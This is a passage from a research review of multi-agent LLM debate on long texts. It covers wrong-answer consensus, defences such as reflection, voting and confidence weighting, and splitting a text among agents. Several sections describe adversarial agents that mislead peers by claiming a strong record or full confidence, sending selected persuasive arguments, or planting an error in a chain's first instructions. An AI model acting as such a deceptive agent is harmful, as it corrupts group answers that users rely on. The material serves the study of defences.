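This is some evidence against the idea that messages persuade mainly because they come last. But the test moved messages within a short debate prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of tokens of story separate the evidence from the discussion.

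Labels describing the peer also affected how persuasive it was. In all three models, a claim that the peer had a strong record on similar questions swayed the agent more than a claim that it was a professor. A peer labeled a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than one with no description. An adversary could exploit this by claiming a good record, and on a long document the other agents might have no quick way to test the claim.

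### Agreement on the wrong answer

Groups can also settle firmly on an error without any adversary. Li and colleagues use the term pseudo-stability for cases where a group gives the same wrong answer in every run, which an engineer could mistake for reliability.

Their own evidence for this is limited because they measured consistency as the spread in accuracy between three runs, which is too few to estimate a spread well. On a set of analogy questions, for example, the standard deviation was 10 or 11 points with two or three agents, zero with five, and higher again with more than five. A standard deviation of zero means only that the three runs got the same number of questions right, and the groups could have missed different questions each time.

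Li and colleagues also apply the term "pseudo-stability" to a different pattern. On philosophy questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.1% with one agent to 60.8% with four, then recovered to 74.5% with eight. To explain this, they followed the discussion of one question about Aristotle's idea of incontinence, which means knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway. Groups of four or five filled their messages with apologies and praise, and some agents confused incontinence with a related concept. In groups of eight, enough agents repeated the correct answer to outweigh the mistake. Li and colleagues call this pseudo-stability because the recovery came from repeating what the model had learned in training, not from better discussion.

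Repetition could rescue the group there because most copies of the model already knew the answer, which they can't do with an invented story.

Batra and colleagues measured agreement on errors more directly, by counting the questions on which all three agents ended with the same wrong answer. Compared with agents working alone, debate raised the share of such questions by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. The groups' majority answers after debate were still about 1.2 points more accurate than an initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more accurate for Llama, though the Llama gain could be chance. However, debate made a unanimous answer a weaker sign that the group was right.

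A longer test ran for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Among groups that had started out divided, between 94% and 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the agents worked alone. Batra and colleagues also converted the correlation between the agents' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

A group of three agents counts as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone.

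Each agent saw only the latest answers, so an accumulating transcript can't be the main reason, although individual answers did get longer. The agents mostly converged on the initial majority's answer. In three-round debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they did so 73% to 83% of the time.

This matters for long documents even if length has no effect on persuasion. If a longer text makes two of three agents more likely to overlook the same passage, debate will tend to persuade the third to agree with them. The group would then appear most certain on the questions where its initial reading was least accurate.

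### Which kinds of length these experiments varied

None of the four studies used a long source document. The table shows what each one changed and how relevant its results are to document length.

| Study | What varied | Material | Long source document? | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Number of agents, with the total conversation padded to a fixed length | Short exam questions | No | Accuracy still rose and fell, but by only a few answers out of 51 |
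| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Relevant, irrelevant or no peer messages; number of peers each agent read | Maths problems and short exam questions | No | Irrelevant text did serious harm to one model on one benchmark; reading more peers did not lower accuracy |
| Ko and colleagues | Length of one adversary's message | Short scenes, exam questions and questions about choosing tools | No | Longer arguments lowered accuracy on most tasks, but they also contained more reasons |
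| Batra and colleagues | Number of rounds; neutral or unrelated text before an agent's answer | Short questions on knowledge, morals and safety | No | Neutral filler made almost no difference; more rounds brought more agreement |

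## Remedies tested when every agent reads the whole text

Researchers have tested most remedies for misled groups only on short questions, too. In the two main exceptions, Zhang and colleagues tested four remedies on the MuSR stories, and Kaesberg and colleagues used MuSR's murder mysteries to compare ways of reaching a decision. Even these texts are only about two pages long.

A remedy can help agents see which answer the text supports, or it can just make them less willing to change their answers. Both kinds improve results in attack experiments, as long as most collaborative agents start with the right answer. But if most of them misread the document, unwillingness to change may stop the one agent that read it correctly from persuading the others.

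### Asking agents to check their own answers

Zhang and colleagues tested self-reflection by showing an agent its own answer and prompting it to double-check the answer, explaining each step. Some agents that the adversary had misled in the previous round became less confident in their earlier answer and corrected it. Agents that had resisted the adversary held to their answer more firmly, and later messages hardly affected them.

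On the MuSR stories, GPT-4.1-mini groups with one adversary generally scored higher on the System Defense Index (SDI) with reflection than without. The results appear only in a chart without printed values, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The extra commitment doesn't depend on the answer being right. If agent B overlooks the snow in the clockmaker's story and names the niece, it may respond to a request to double-check with only a longer case against her. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to reread the story. Having every agent reflect after every reply also doubles the number of replies the group writes.

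Kaesberg and colleagues tested a similar check at the end of a discussion, without an adversary. They showed agents the group's final answer and asked them to accept it or challenge it with a new solution. When the answers were planted, the agents challenged 99% of irrelevant ones and 75% of wrong ones that another model had written. But challenging the group's real answers did not improve the results, and on the two reasoning benchmarks it made the solution worse in about 3% of cases. Adding related text from Wikipedia made no noticeable difference.

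Agents also challenged the final answer less often when they could see the discussion that produced it. The rate of challenges fell by about 10%, and by 60% on StrategyQA, a set of short questions that take several steps of reasoning. A checker that sees only the document and the proposed answer might therefore be more independent than one that has read the whole transcript. The test did not include MuSR.

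### Adding collaborative agents

Against a single adversary on MuSR, larger groups scored around 0.8, compared with around 0.4 for a lone agent. Larger groups may be inherently more robust, or each added collaborative agent may help by reducing the adversary's share of the group.

Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures for short questions help distinguish between these explanations, because some of their groups differ in size but have the same share of adversaries. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost between the first and third rounds. The headings give the number of collaborative agents, then the number of adversaries.

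| Model | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 59 | 45 | 42 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52 | 47 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 41 | 31 | 20 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 14 | 47 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Doubling the number of both collaborative agents and adversaries made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, reduced the loss by 5 to 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama, and increased it for QwQ. Adding four collaborative agents against a single adversary cut the loss by 41 to 52 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, but outnumbering the adversary seems to explain most of the benefit.

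With long documents, accidental misreading may be a bigger problem than deliberate attack. An engineer can outnumber one hostile agent by adding more copies of a model. But if the document's length makes 40% of the copies misread it, adding copies leaves that share at about 40%. If all the copies overlook the same passage, adding more enlarges the wrong majority, and any other agent that noticed the passage faces more opposition.

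Each additional agent also has to process the whole document. Five agents process about 10,000 tokens to read the 2,000-token clockmaker's story once each, and about 670,000 to read a novel of 100,000 words. The number of messages read grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent reads one message from each of the others per round, five agents read 20 messages per round and ten agents read 90.

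### Do larger groups reliably resist?

Two other studies found less benefit from larger groups. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, concluded that adding agents or rounds has a limited effect. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found that neither more agents nor more rounds reliably reduces the harm from a persuasive adversary.

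The conflict with the earlier study is smaller than it looks. Amayuelas and colleagues tested groups of two to six agents, one of them an adversary, over three rounds. Zhang and colleagues used the same group sizes in their tests with a single adversary. In both studies, final accuracy was generally higher in larger groups. However, Zhang and colleagues found that larger groups lost much less accuracy during the discussion than smaller ones, while Amayuelas and colleagues found that they lost a similar proportion.

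The adversary's instructions can't explain this, because the two studies used almost the same wording. Several other differences might:

- **Questions.** Amayuelas and colleagues varied group size only on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Copies of one model may share a misconception, so extra copies offer less protection. An adversary may also find it easier to argue for a wrong answer that many people believe.
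- **Models.** The 2024 study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also had the largest remaining loss in the later study, 17 points, when five collaborative agents faced one adversary.
- **Measure.** Amayuelas and colleagues counted the adversary's vote in the group's majority. A pair with one adversary therefore scored close to zero, and part of the improvement in larger groups is just the arithmetic of voting. The SDI counts only collaborative agents.

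The results for extra rounds have a similar explanation. Amayuelas and colleagues ran groups of three for up to nine rounds and found that agents that gave up the right answer did not return to it. With two collaborative agents and one adversary, the majority changes from the right answer to the wrong one if one collaborative agent switches. In a larger group, a misled agent may still see a correct majority and rejoin it, as happened in one of the debates Zhang and colleagues describe.

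In the 2026 study, Kraidia and colleagues report that an adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Such attacks could be stronger when the adversary wrote several arguments and sent the most convincing one, or when it used retrieved text to support its case. Even poor retrieved text could make a flawed argument more credible.

Amayuelas and colleagues had tested the first of these techniques on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o groups gained 2.6 points over the course of the debate against the ordinary adversary, but lost 5.0 when the adversary used selected arguments. GPT-3.5 groups lost 25.6 points in the first case and 32.4 in the second. Adding agents may therefore protect a group against a weak adversary but not a stronger one, which fits the finding that extra agents do not "reliably" help.

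Kaesberg and colleagues tested groups without an adversary. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose slightly as groups grew from one agent to ten, and fell slightly as the discussion before the vote grew from one round to ten. They recommend adding agents rather than rounds. Of these studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues varied group size on MuSR stories, and none varied it on longer documents.

### Reaching agreement before the adversary arrives

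Zhang and colleagues also kept the adversary out of the discussion until the collaborative agents had agreed, which took at most three rounds. The whole discussion lasted six rounds, to give the adversary time to influence the others. Groups of two to five GPT-4.1-mini agents resisted the adversary better on MuSR when it joined after they had reached a consensus, and so did GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 groups on short questions.

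Some of this improvement could come from how the SDI treats time. Suppose an adversary is present from the start of a six-round discussion, and an agent gives way permanently in round 2. The agent's score is 2/7 × 1/6, or about 0.05. If the adversary arrives in round 4 and the agent gives way in round 5, the score is 5/7 × 4/6, or about 0.48. The agent holds out for one round in both cases, but the second score is ten times as high. The paper doesn't say whether the scores include the rounds before the adversary arrived. If they do, the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

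The remedy also requires knowing which agent to keep out. An engineer can delay messages from an outside source but can't identify an adversary that has belonged to the group since the beginning.

An early consensus is only as reliable as the agents' reading of the text. In Batra and colleagues' debates, groups that first split two to one and later agreed usually adopted the initial majority's answer, whether or not it was right. If A alone notices the snow, three rounds of private discussion may end with everyone naming the niece. The group would then resist a newcomer who correctly points to the railway line as much as it would resist an adversary.

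### Delaying the exchange of answers

Groups resisted the adversary best when all agents spoke at once, both on MuSR and on short questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the delay in reading one another's answers. But the delay applies to all messages, so A's remark about the snow takes longer to reach B, as does C's false accusation. These groups also tended to have a wider range of answers at the end of a round, so a fixed limit of three rounds may leave them undecided.

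Kaesberg and colleagues tested two similar arrangements without an adversary. In their default procedure, agents take turns, and later speakers often only refine the first agent's answer. All-Agents Drafting makes every agent write its own solution before any discussion, much like the hybrid order in the attack experiment. Collective Improvement also starts with independent solutions, but then shows agents only the solutions from the previous turn. Agents can't respond to each other within a turn, so the procedure is close to simultaneous talk.

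On StrategyQA, All-Agents Drafting raised accuracy by a reported 3.3 percentage points and Collective Improvement by 7.4. (The paper's averages for All-Agents Drafting, 58.3% before and 62.8% after, imply a gain of 4.5 points.) The speaking orders therefore rank the same in both studies, even though one measures resistance to an adversary and the other ordinary accuracy.

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity of the final answers fell from 0.888 to 0.845 with Collective Improvement. But a prompt telling agents to be critical reduced similarity just as much, to 0.843, and raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone isn't enough to produce the gains. Independent first readings probably help because they prevent one early mistake from shaping every later answer.

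For long documents, independent drafting has the advantage that each agent must use the text before it sees a peer's shorter, easier answer. But Collective Improvement was tested only on short questions. It also works only with voting, because its agents cannot respond to one another in turn and so cannot edit a shared solution.

### Voting or consensus on the MuSR stories

The choice of decision rule appears to make a large difference on MuSR. Kaesberg and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on the murder mysteries, where guessing would score about 50%. Voting averaged 54.8%, slightly better than guessing, while consensus did much worse than guessing, with an average of 28.4%.

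Kaesberg and colleagues say that the larger Llama model followed the MuSR prompt but the smaller one didn't, so much of the gap seems to come from replies that didn't do what the prompt asked.

The larger model's results support this explanation:

| Method on MuSR murder mysteries | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 25.8% | 63.2% |
| Single agent, reasoning step by step | 29.5% | 66.8% |
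| Voting, average of three rules | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| Consensus, average of three rules | 28.4% | 60.9% |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, voting and consensus scored about the same, and a single agent that reasoned step by step scored higher than both. Each method was tested on 152 stories in each of three runs, so a gap of six or seven points is suggestive but not conclusive. There is no sign that group discussion helped the stronger model with these texts.

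The MuSR gap also inflates the study's main result, that voting beats consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. That figure is the average of 26.4 points on MuSR, 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.2 on StrategyQA. Without MuSR, the average would be 6.7. For the larger model, the average over all three benchmarks is 4.4.

SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Voting did better than consensus overall and on the questions with answers. Consensus did better on the questions without answers, and its stricter forms did best. An agent that invents an answer may win a vote but is less likely to get everyone's agreement. People who ask about a long contract often don't know whether it answers their question, so neither rule is safe in every case.

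Agents took an average of 3.38 rounds to decide by voting and 1.42 by consensus, partly because they could not vote until after the third turn. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that answers that looked correct but contained some false statements could easily win a vote. Consensus gives agents more chances to catch such statements, but an adversary that never agrees can prevent a unanimous decision.

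### Limiting who reads whom

If each agent reads messages from fewer peers, a misleading message reaches fewer agents at once, and each transcript is shorter. With messages of 400 tokens, reading two peers instead of six reduces what an agent receives per round from 2,400 tokens to 800.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of seven agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The agents judged whether 448 short claims from a fact-checking website were true. Each agent read only its two neighbours in the sparsest network, a ring, and all six peers in the densest. The group stopped when everyone agreed or after ten rounds.

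Limiting the number of neighbours each agent could communicate with did not improve accuracy. With the best setting for GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 79% with two neighbours to 85% with six, but the standard errors were as high as nearly 9 points, so the rise may be due to chance. The average time to agreement fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4, so total token use was slightly lower with six neighbours.

Han and colleagues still warn that denser networks increase the risk of "wrong-but-sure cascades", in which agents quickly and confidently agree on an error. The average accuracy doesn't rule this out, because dense networks can spread right answers faster on most questions and wrong ones faster on the rest. Fast agreement would be harmful on a long document that most agents misread. The experiment included no adversary or long text, so it doesn't show how inaccurate individual readers must be before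 a dense network becomes a disadvantage.

Another option is to limit what the messages contain. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models hold on to their first answers more firmly than other models, and become much more persuasive when they share their thinking. Hiding that thinking could make them less persuasive when they argue for a wrong answer, but would make them equally less persuasive when they have found the crucial passage. Reasoning models can still be swayed. QwQ-32B lost little accuracy against one adversary, but lost 47 points when two copies of it faced two adversaries.

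When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents share only their reasoning and not their answers, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 6.4 points and the agents' final answers became more alike.

### Giving more weight to confident agents

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, each agent reported a confidence between 0 and 1 and a judgement, with 1 for "false" and 0 for "true". A formula then combined the agent's own judgement with its neighbours':

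score = [α × c × y + (1 − α) × Σ(cⱼ × yⱼ)] / [α × c + (1 − α) × Σcⱼ]

Here c and y are the agent's own confidence and judgement, and cⱼ and yⱼ are those of neighbour j. The agent's next judgement is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The setting α controls how much the agent relies on itself, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

If all agents are equally confident and both neighbours in a ring disagree with an agent, the agent switches at α = 0.5 because the neighbours together have twice its weight. At α = 0.75, it keeps its answer because its weight is 0.75 and the neighbours' combined weight is 0.5. If it reads all six peers at this α, at least five must disagree before it switches.

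Groups usually did best at α = 0.75, with accuracy 2 to 10 points higher than groups that used neither the formula nor the confidence scores. But groups still reached agreement at α = 1, where the formula ignores the neighbours. The text that agents exchanged must therefore have influenced their judgements in some other way, so the formula doesn't fully control conformity.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, used confidence to select which agents should talk. They had found that most exchanges in ordinary debates are useless or harmful. In debates about school maths problems, an agent went from a wrong answer to a right one in at most 17% of the cases they counted. Their method has four steps:

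1. Every agent answers alone.
2. The software groups agents that gave the same answer and chooses the most confident agent in each group as its leader. Confidence here is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.
3. Only the leaders exchange answers, and only where the software predicts that reading another leader will help. The other agents keep their answers. The software then regroups the agents for the next round.
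4. A model reads all the agents' answers and writes the final one.

On short maths, exam and programming tasks, the method cut the average waiting time relative to ordinary debate by 55.5% with Llama 3 8B and 50.1% with Qwen2.5-14B. Its average accuracy was 65.0% with Llama and 86.0% with Qwen. The paper's efficiency scores imply that ordinary debate was about equally accurate, so the benefit was mainly speed.

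The reported tests had no adversary, so its effect can only be inferred from the rules. Suppose four agents name the lodger and an adversary names the niece. The adversary becomes a leader because no other agent gave its answer. It then faces one other leader instead of a majority of four. But only that leader reads its message, so it can mislead at most one agent per round.

The prediction in step 3 is more worrying for long texts. When two leaders disagree, the main part of the predicted benefit is 4 × c × (1 − c) × d, where c is the reader's confidence and d is the other leader's. If d is 0.9, the result is 0.17 when the reader's confidence is 0.95, and 0.86 when it is 0.6. The software therefore favours sending a confident dissenter's message to an uncertain reader. This helps when the dissenter is right, but if a long document makes honest agents less certain, the same rule exposes them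 to a confident adversary when they are easiest to mislead.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when models differ. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes a group of GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok 4.20. Grok changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, and its reasoning persuaded Qwen 324 times, yet it was among the least accurate. The task used pictures of leaves rather than long texts, so the result is only a general warning. In a more direct test by Lee and colleagues, an adversary that always claimed full confidence made the accuracy of a confidence-weighted group collapse.

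### Warnings, monitoring and restarts

The simplest remedy is a sentence warning agents that one of their peers may try to mislead them. Amayuelas and colleagues tested such a warning on TruthfulQA with all five of their models. It usually raised accuracy and reduced agreement with the adversary, but not for every model, and they concluded that a simple warning is not enough. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader had to resist a misleading adviser. The outcome depended strongly on the wording of the leader's prompt, the task, and the number, order and names of the agents, so a warning that works in one arrangement may fail in another.

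An agent that distrusts its peers may also reject correct messages about passages it missed, and these messages are the main benefit of having several readers.

A system can also skip discussion when it seems unnecessary. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, agents first answer independently and debate only if the share that agrees falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Under that rule, four agents naming the lodger would settle the case before an adversary could argue for the niece, whether or not the four were right.

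How often that happens depends on how well the agents read. If five collaborative agents choose between two suspects, make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, the rule skips the debate in 74% of cases, and about 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If each agent is right 60% of the time, those figures become 42% and 21%. A threshold that works on short texts could therefore let through many more errors on long ones, and shared mistakes would make this worse.

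*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes monitoring agents' uncertainty during an exchange and restarting the exchange when it appears to be failing. On a long document, a restart would also clear the transcript, so agents could return to the text without thousands of tokens of argument in between. But identical agents may repeat the original mistake. The monitor also needs an uncertainty signal that distinguishes a misled agent from one reading a difficult text. Stated confidence is unlikely to provide that signal, since models that followed their peers in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* did not consistently report higher confidence afterwards.

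### Making agents return to the document

All of these remedies change how agents treat one another's answers. A more direct approach would be to make an agent find support in the document before changing its answer. For example, before B switches from the lodger to the niece, the software could prompt B for quotes that justify the switch and check that they appear in the story.

Single-model results give some reason to expect that a short list of verified quotations would help a group of agents. In experiments by Du, Tian and colleagues, Mistral 7B solved far more maths problems embedded in long text when it first recited the evidence and then worked from a short prompt. The list could also put the relevant passages next to the peers' claims in each agent's context, instead of thousands of tokens earlier.

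None of the tests described here measures whether quoting or rereading the text makes a group harder to mislead. With the self-reflection prompt, agents look at the answer again but do not have to quote the text. In the study by Kaesberg and colleagues, the voting prompt repeats the question next to the candidate answers, and on MuSR the question would normally include the story. But they did not compare this with a vote without the story, so the effect of rereading is unknown.

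A quotation requirement would catch an adversary that invents a witness or misquotes an alibi, but not one that quotes the niece's quarrel accurately and leaves out the snow. To catch that omission, agents would also have to look for evidence against the answer they are about to adopt. This search is harder to verify automatically and takes longer as the document grows.

### Results and costs compared

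In the table, "stories" means MuSR texts of about 1,000 tokens, and "short" means questions or claims of at most a few paragraphs.

| Remedy | Text length tested | Effect | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (Zhang and colleagues) | Stories and short | Generally higher SDI; no printed values for stories | An extra reply per check; can entrench a wrong answer |
| More collaborative agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Stories and short | SDI on stories rose from about 0.4 to 0.8 against one adversary | Every agent reads the whole text; messages grow with the square of group size |
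| Consensus before the adversary enters (Zhang and colleagues) | Stories and short | Higher SDI, possibly inflated by the scoring | Up to three extra rounds; protects early errors |
| Simultaneous exchange (Zhang and colleagues) | Stories and short | Best SDI on stories about 0.9, against 0.7 with turn-taking | Corrections also arrive late |
| Voting instead of consensus (Kaesberg and colleagues) | Stories and short | No gain on stories with Llama 3 70B; no adversary | 3.38 rounds instead of 1.42 |
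| All-Agents Drafting (Kaesberg and colleagues) | Short | Accuracy up 3.3 points; no adversary | A full draft from every agent |
| Collective Improvement (Kaesberg and colleagues) | Short | Accuracy up 7.4 points; no adversary | Works only with voting |
| Warning about an adversary (Amayuelas and colleagues) | Short | Helped most models, but not all | One sentence; may make agents reject good corrections |
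| Fewer neighbours (Han and colleagues) | Short | No gain in accuracy; no adversary | More rounds to reach agreement |
| Confidence weighting (Han and colleagues) | Short | Accuracy up 2 to 10 points; no adversary | An adversary can claim high confidence |
| Confident leaders and fewer links (Ma and colleagues) | Short | About the same accuracy as debate in half the time; no adversary | May direct a confident error to uncertain readers |

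## Systems that divide the text among agents

Dividing a text among agents shortens the part each agent has to search. If ten agents split a 100,000-word novel evenly, each reads 10,000 words, or about 13,000 tokens. The models in Eliav's study answered simple lookup questions almost perfectly at that length.

The drawback of dividing the text is that when one agent reports on its part, the others can't check the report against the text. They can judge it only by whether it sounds plausible and fits what they know.

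### Passing notes down a line

In *Chain of Agents*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the MuSR attacks), each worker in the line writes a note from four inputs:

noteᵢ = model(instructions, noteᵢ₋₁, partᵢ, question)

The first worker starts with an empty note. Each later worker adds evidence from its own part, combines it with the note it received, or passes the note on if its part contains nothing useful. The manager agent, which gives the final answer, never sees the text.

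This lets one agent build on another's finding. Suppose the first worker on the clockmaker's story notes that snow has closed the railway. When the second worker reads the lodger's claim that he took the evening train, it can tell that he is lying. But the first worker has little reason to mention the snow, because the lodger's claim appears only in a later part of the text. If the first worker leaves the snow out, no later worker can find out about it.

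Zhang and colleagues compared the line of agents with two parallel arrangements, using text-bison, a PaLM 2 model with an 8,000-token context window. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Arrangement | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reading until its window is full | 45.57 | 26.87 | 11.96 |
| Parallel workers, majority vote | 42.96 | 26.66 | 11.27 |
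| Parallel workers, notes to a manager | 50.62 | 29.40 | 17.04 |
| Workers in a line | 53.62 | 37.09 | 25.26 |
| Average number of workers in the line | 2.35 | 2.88 | 12.45 |

Having the workers vote on an answer did slightly worse than truncating the text. When twelve workers split a book and only one has the relevant page, the other eleven vote without evidence. Having workers send notes to a manager worked better, but workers reading in parallel can't use one another's findings while they read.

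The line also beat Claude 3 models that read up to 200,000 tokens at once, but that comparison is weaker than the scores suggest. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, Claude 3 Opus scored 6.56 alone and 23.96 in a line. Text-bison, an older model with a window of only 8,000 tokens, scored 11.96 alone. Opus is unlikely to have understood less from a whole book than text-bison did from a fraction of one. Its low score may partly reflect how it worded its answers, since answers are scored by word overlap, and a correct answer that runs to several sentences scores lower.

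Another large gain probably had little to do with dividing the text. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, Gemini Ultra scored 58.6% when it read up to 32,000 tokens directly and 80.6% when it worked as a line of agents. But the texts used 1.31 workers on average, so at least two-thirds of them went whole to a single worker. Taking notes before answering may have helped more than dividing the text.

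Reading order also mattered. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several passages, the line scored 37.09 when it read forwards and 29.77 when it read backwards. But it sometimes found different answers when it read in different orders. When Zhang and colleagues ran the line in five random orders and kept the best answer to each question, it scored 60.16, compared with 55.74 for five forward runs. In the clockmaker's story, a backward reader would see the lodger's alibi first, which would give it a reason to report the snow.

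Keeping the best answer requires knowing which one is right. When a model had to choose among the five random orders, the score rose by about 5 points to 42.37, but this required five times as much reading.

When agents work in a line, each rewriting the note it receives, an early fact can be lost at every step. If each agent keeps a given fact 98% of the time, a fact from the first of ten parts survives the nine later rewrites 83% of the time. Errors can also pass down the line. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in chain-shaped workflows, and the share of agents that adopted it rose step by step. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied real evidence.

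### A leader that questions its readers

In *LONGAGENT*, by Zhao and colleagues, a leader agent breaks the user's question into simpler ones and sends them, one at a time, to all the reader agents, each of which has one part of the text. For example, to find out which team a tournament's best player belongs to, the leader first asks who the player was. Each reader answers from its part or replies that it found no answer there. The leader then asks another question, resolves a conflict between readers, or gives the final answer.

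Invented answers make conflicts common. Training on more unanswerable examples raised the rate of correct refusals from 51.0% to 78.6%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 83.3% to 78.3%. Even at the higher refusal rate, 40 readers with nothing relevant in their parts would invent about nine answers.

When readers disagree, the leader groups those that gave the same answer, picks one reader from each of two groups, joins their parts of the text and asks the question again. A reader that invented an answer usually corrects it once it has the evidence.

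In one example, the question was which publication had carried an article by Sander. Twenty-two readers named the Wall Street Journal and one correctly named the Yale Law Journal, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong publication. The leader combined the lone reader's part of the text with a part from one of the 22, and the new answer was the Yale Law Journal. The leader then removed 21 of the wrong answers at once. The last was in a separate group because it had a capital letter in "The", so removing it took a second comparison.

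Across texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, this procedure raised accuracy by an average of 18.9%. It also makes agents return to the document, which the shared-reading experiments did not test. But it starts only when two readers give different answers. If the reader with the stationmaster's page says it is unrelated to the killing, the leader ignores that reply and no conflict arises. The procedure is therefore better at catching invented evidence than omissions. Zhao and colleagues tested it on honest mistakes, not on readers instructed to mislead.

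Zhao and colleagues' overall results are now mainly of historical interest. A team of agents running on LLaMA 2 7B, which they had trained for these tasks, averaged 81.5% when the answer was in one document, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4 Turbo reading the whole text. When the question needed two documents, the team led by less, 55.3% to 50.4%. With GPT-3.5, which they had not trained for these tasks, the leads were 6.8 and 1.5 points. They attribute the smaller lead on two-document questions to the 7B model's difficulty in breaking down complex questions.

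### Errors of splitting, reading and merging

The simplest arrangement has all workers read at the same time, with no messages between them, and a manager merge their reports. To explain when this works, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three kinds of loss:

- **Splitting** loses information that no set of short reports can carry, even if every worker and the manager perform perfectly.
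- **Reading** loses information when workers make mistakes about their own parts.
- **Merging** loses information when the manager combines good reports badly.

The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If splitting keeps 90%, reading 80% and merging 95%, the system keeps about 68%.

Bad instructions can cause errors even on an easy task. Suppose two workers must find the second-smallest number in a list, and one has 1, 2 and 9 while the other has 5, 6 and 7. If each reports the second-smallest number in its own part, the manager receives 2 and 6 and can't tell that 2 is the answer. Xu and colleagues used a planner, a model that writes the instructions for the other agents. For this task, it told each worker to report its two smallest numbers, which would give the manager 1, 2, 5 and 6 in this example.

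The table shows their results on texts of 128,000 tokens. The "split" columns give the score at the best of the tested part sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. All scores are out of 100 and measure accuracy, except those for open questions and summaries, which measure word overlap.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | GPT-4o-mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
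|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summarise a book | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Division helped most when each worker could do its share without knowing what was in the other parts. On the number task, both models also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33 when it read the whole list. Division did not help to name the masked character, because the clues lie in how the characters talk to one another throughout the script. Llama scored only 4 on that task when the script was split into parts of 1,000 tokens.

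Choosing the best part size after seeing the results somewhat overstates the benefit of dividing the text. On the open questions, Llama scored 63 with parts of 16,000 tokens, but 44 with parts of 1,000 and 41 with parts of 64,000, both worse than when it read the whole text. But the right size is fairly easy to find in advance. Trying each size on five documents was enough to match the best score on the open questions for all three models tested. Overlapping the parts by 1,000 tokens, so that fewer passages were split, gave mixed results and lowered Llama's score on the open questions from 63 to 54.

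Xu and colleagues could not measure the three losses directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with part size and with the manager's instructions. They also prove that dividing a text eventually works better than giving it whole to a single model, if the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the text's length and the loss per part stays bounded. The length at which this happens depends on the model. GPT-4o already scored 100 on the lookup task at 128,000 tokens, so dividing the text could not raise its score. Gemini 3.5 Flash later scored at least 93% on Eliav's lookups at 512,000 tokens.

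Researchers are still developing systems that divide a text among agents. *Long Context Scaling* (2025), for example, organises the agents' work around questions. But the comparisons with whole-text reading described here include no models newer than 2024, so they can't show whether a 2026 model still gains from dividing the text on tasks that draw on many passages.

MuSR stories are poorly suited to being divided among agents. They are only about 1,000 tokens long, and solving them depends on combining remarks from different parts of the story. Dividing them would also leave a collaborative agent without the text it needs to refute an adversary.

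### Ten readers and a second opinion

Small error rates add up when every part matters. If ten readers each report correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten reports are correct with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

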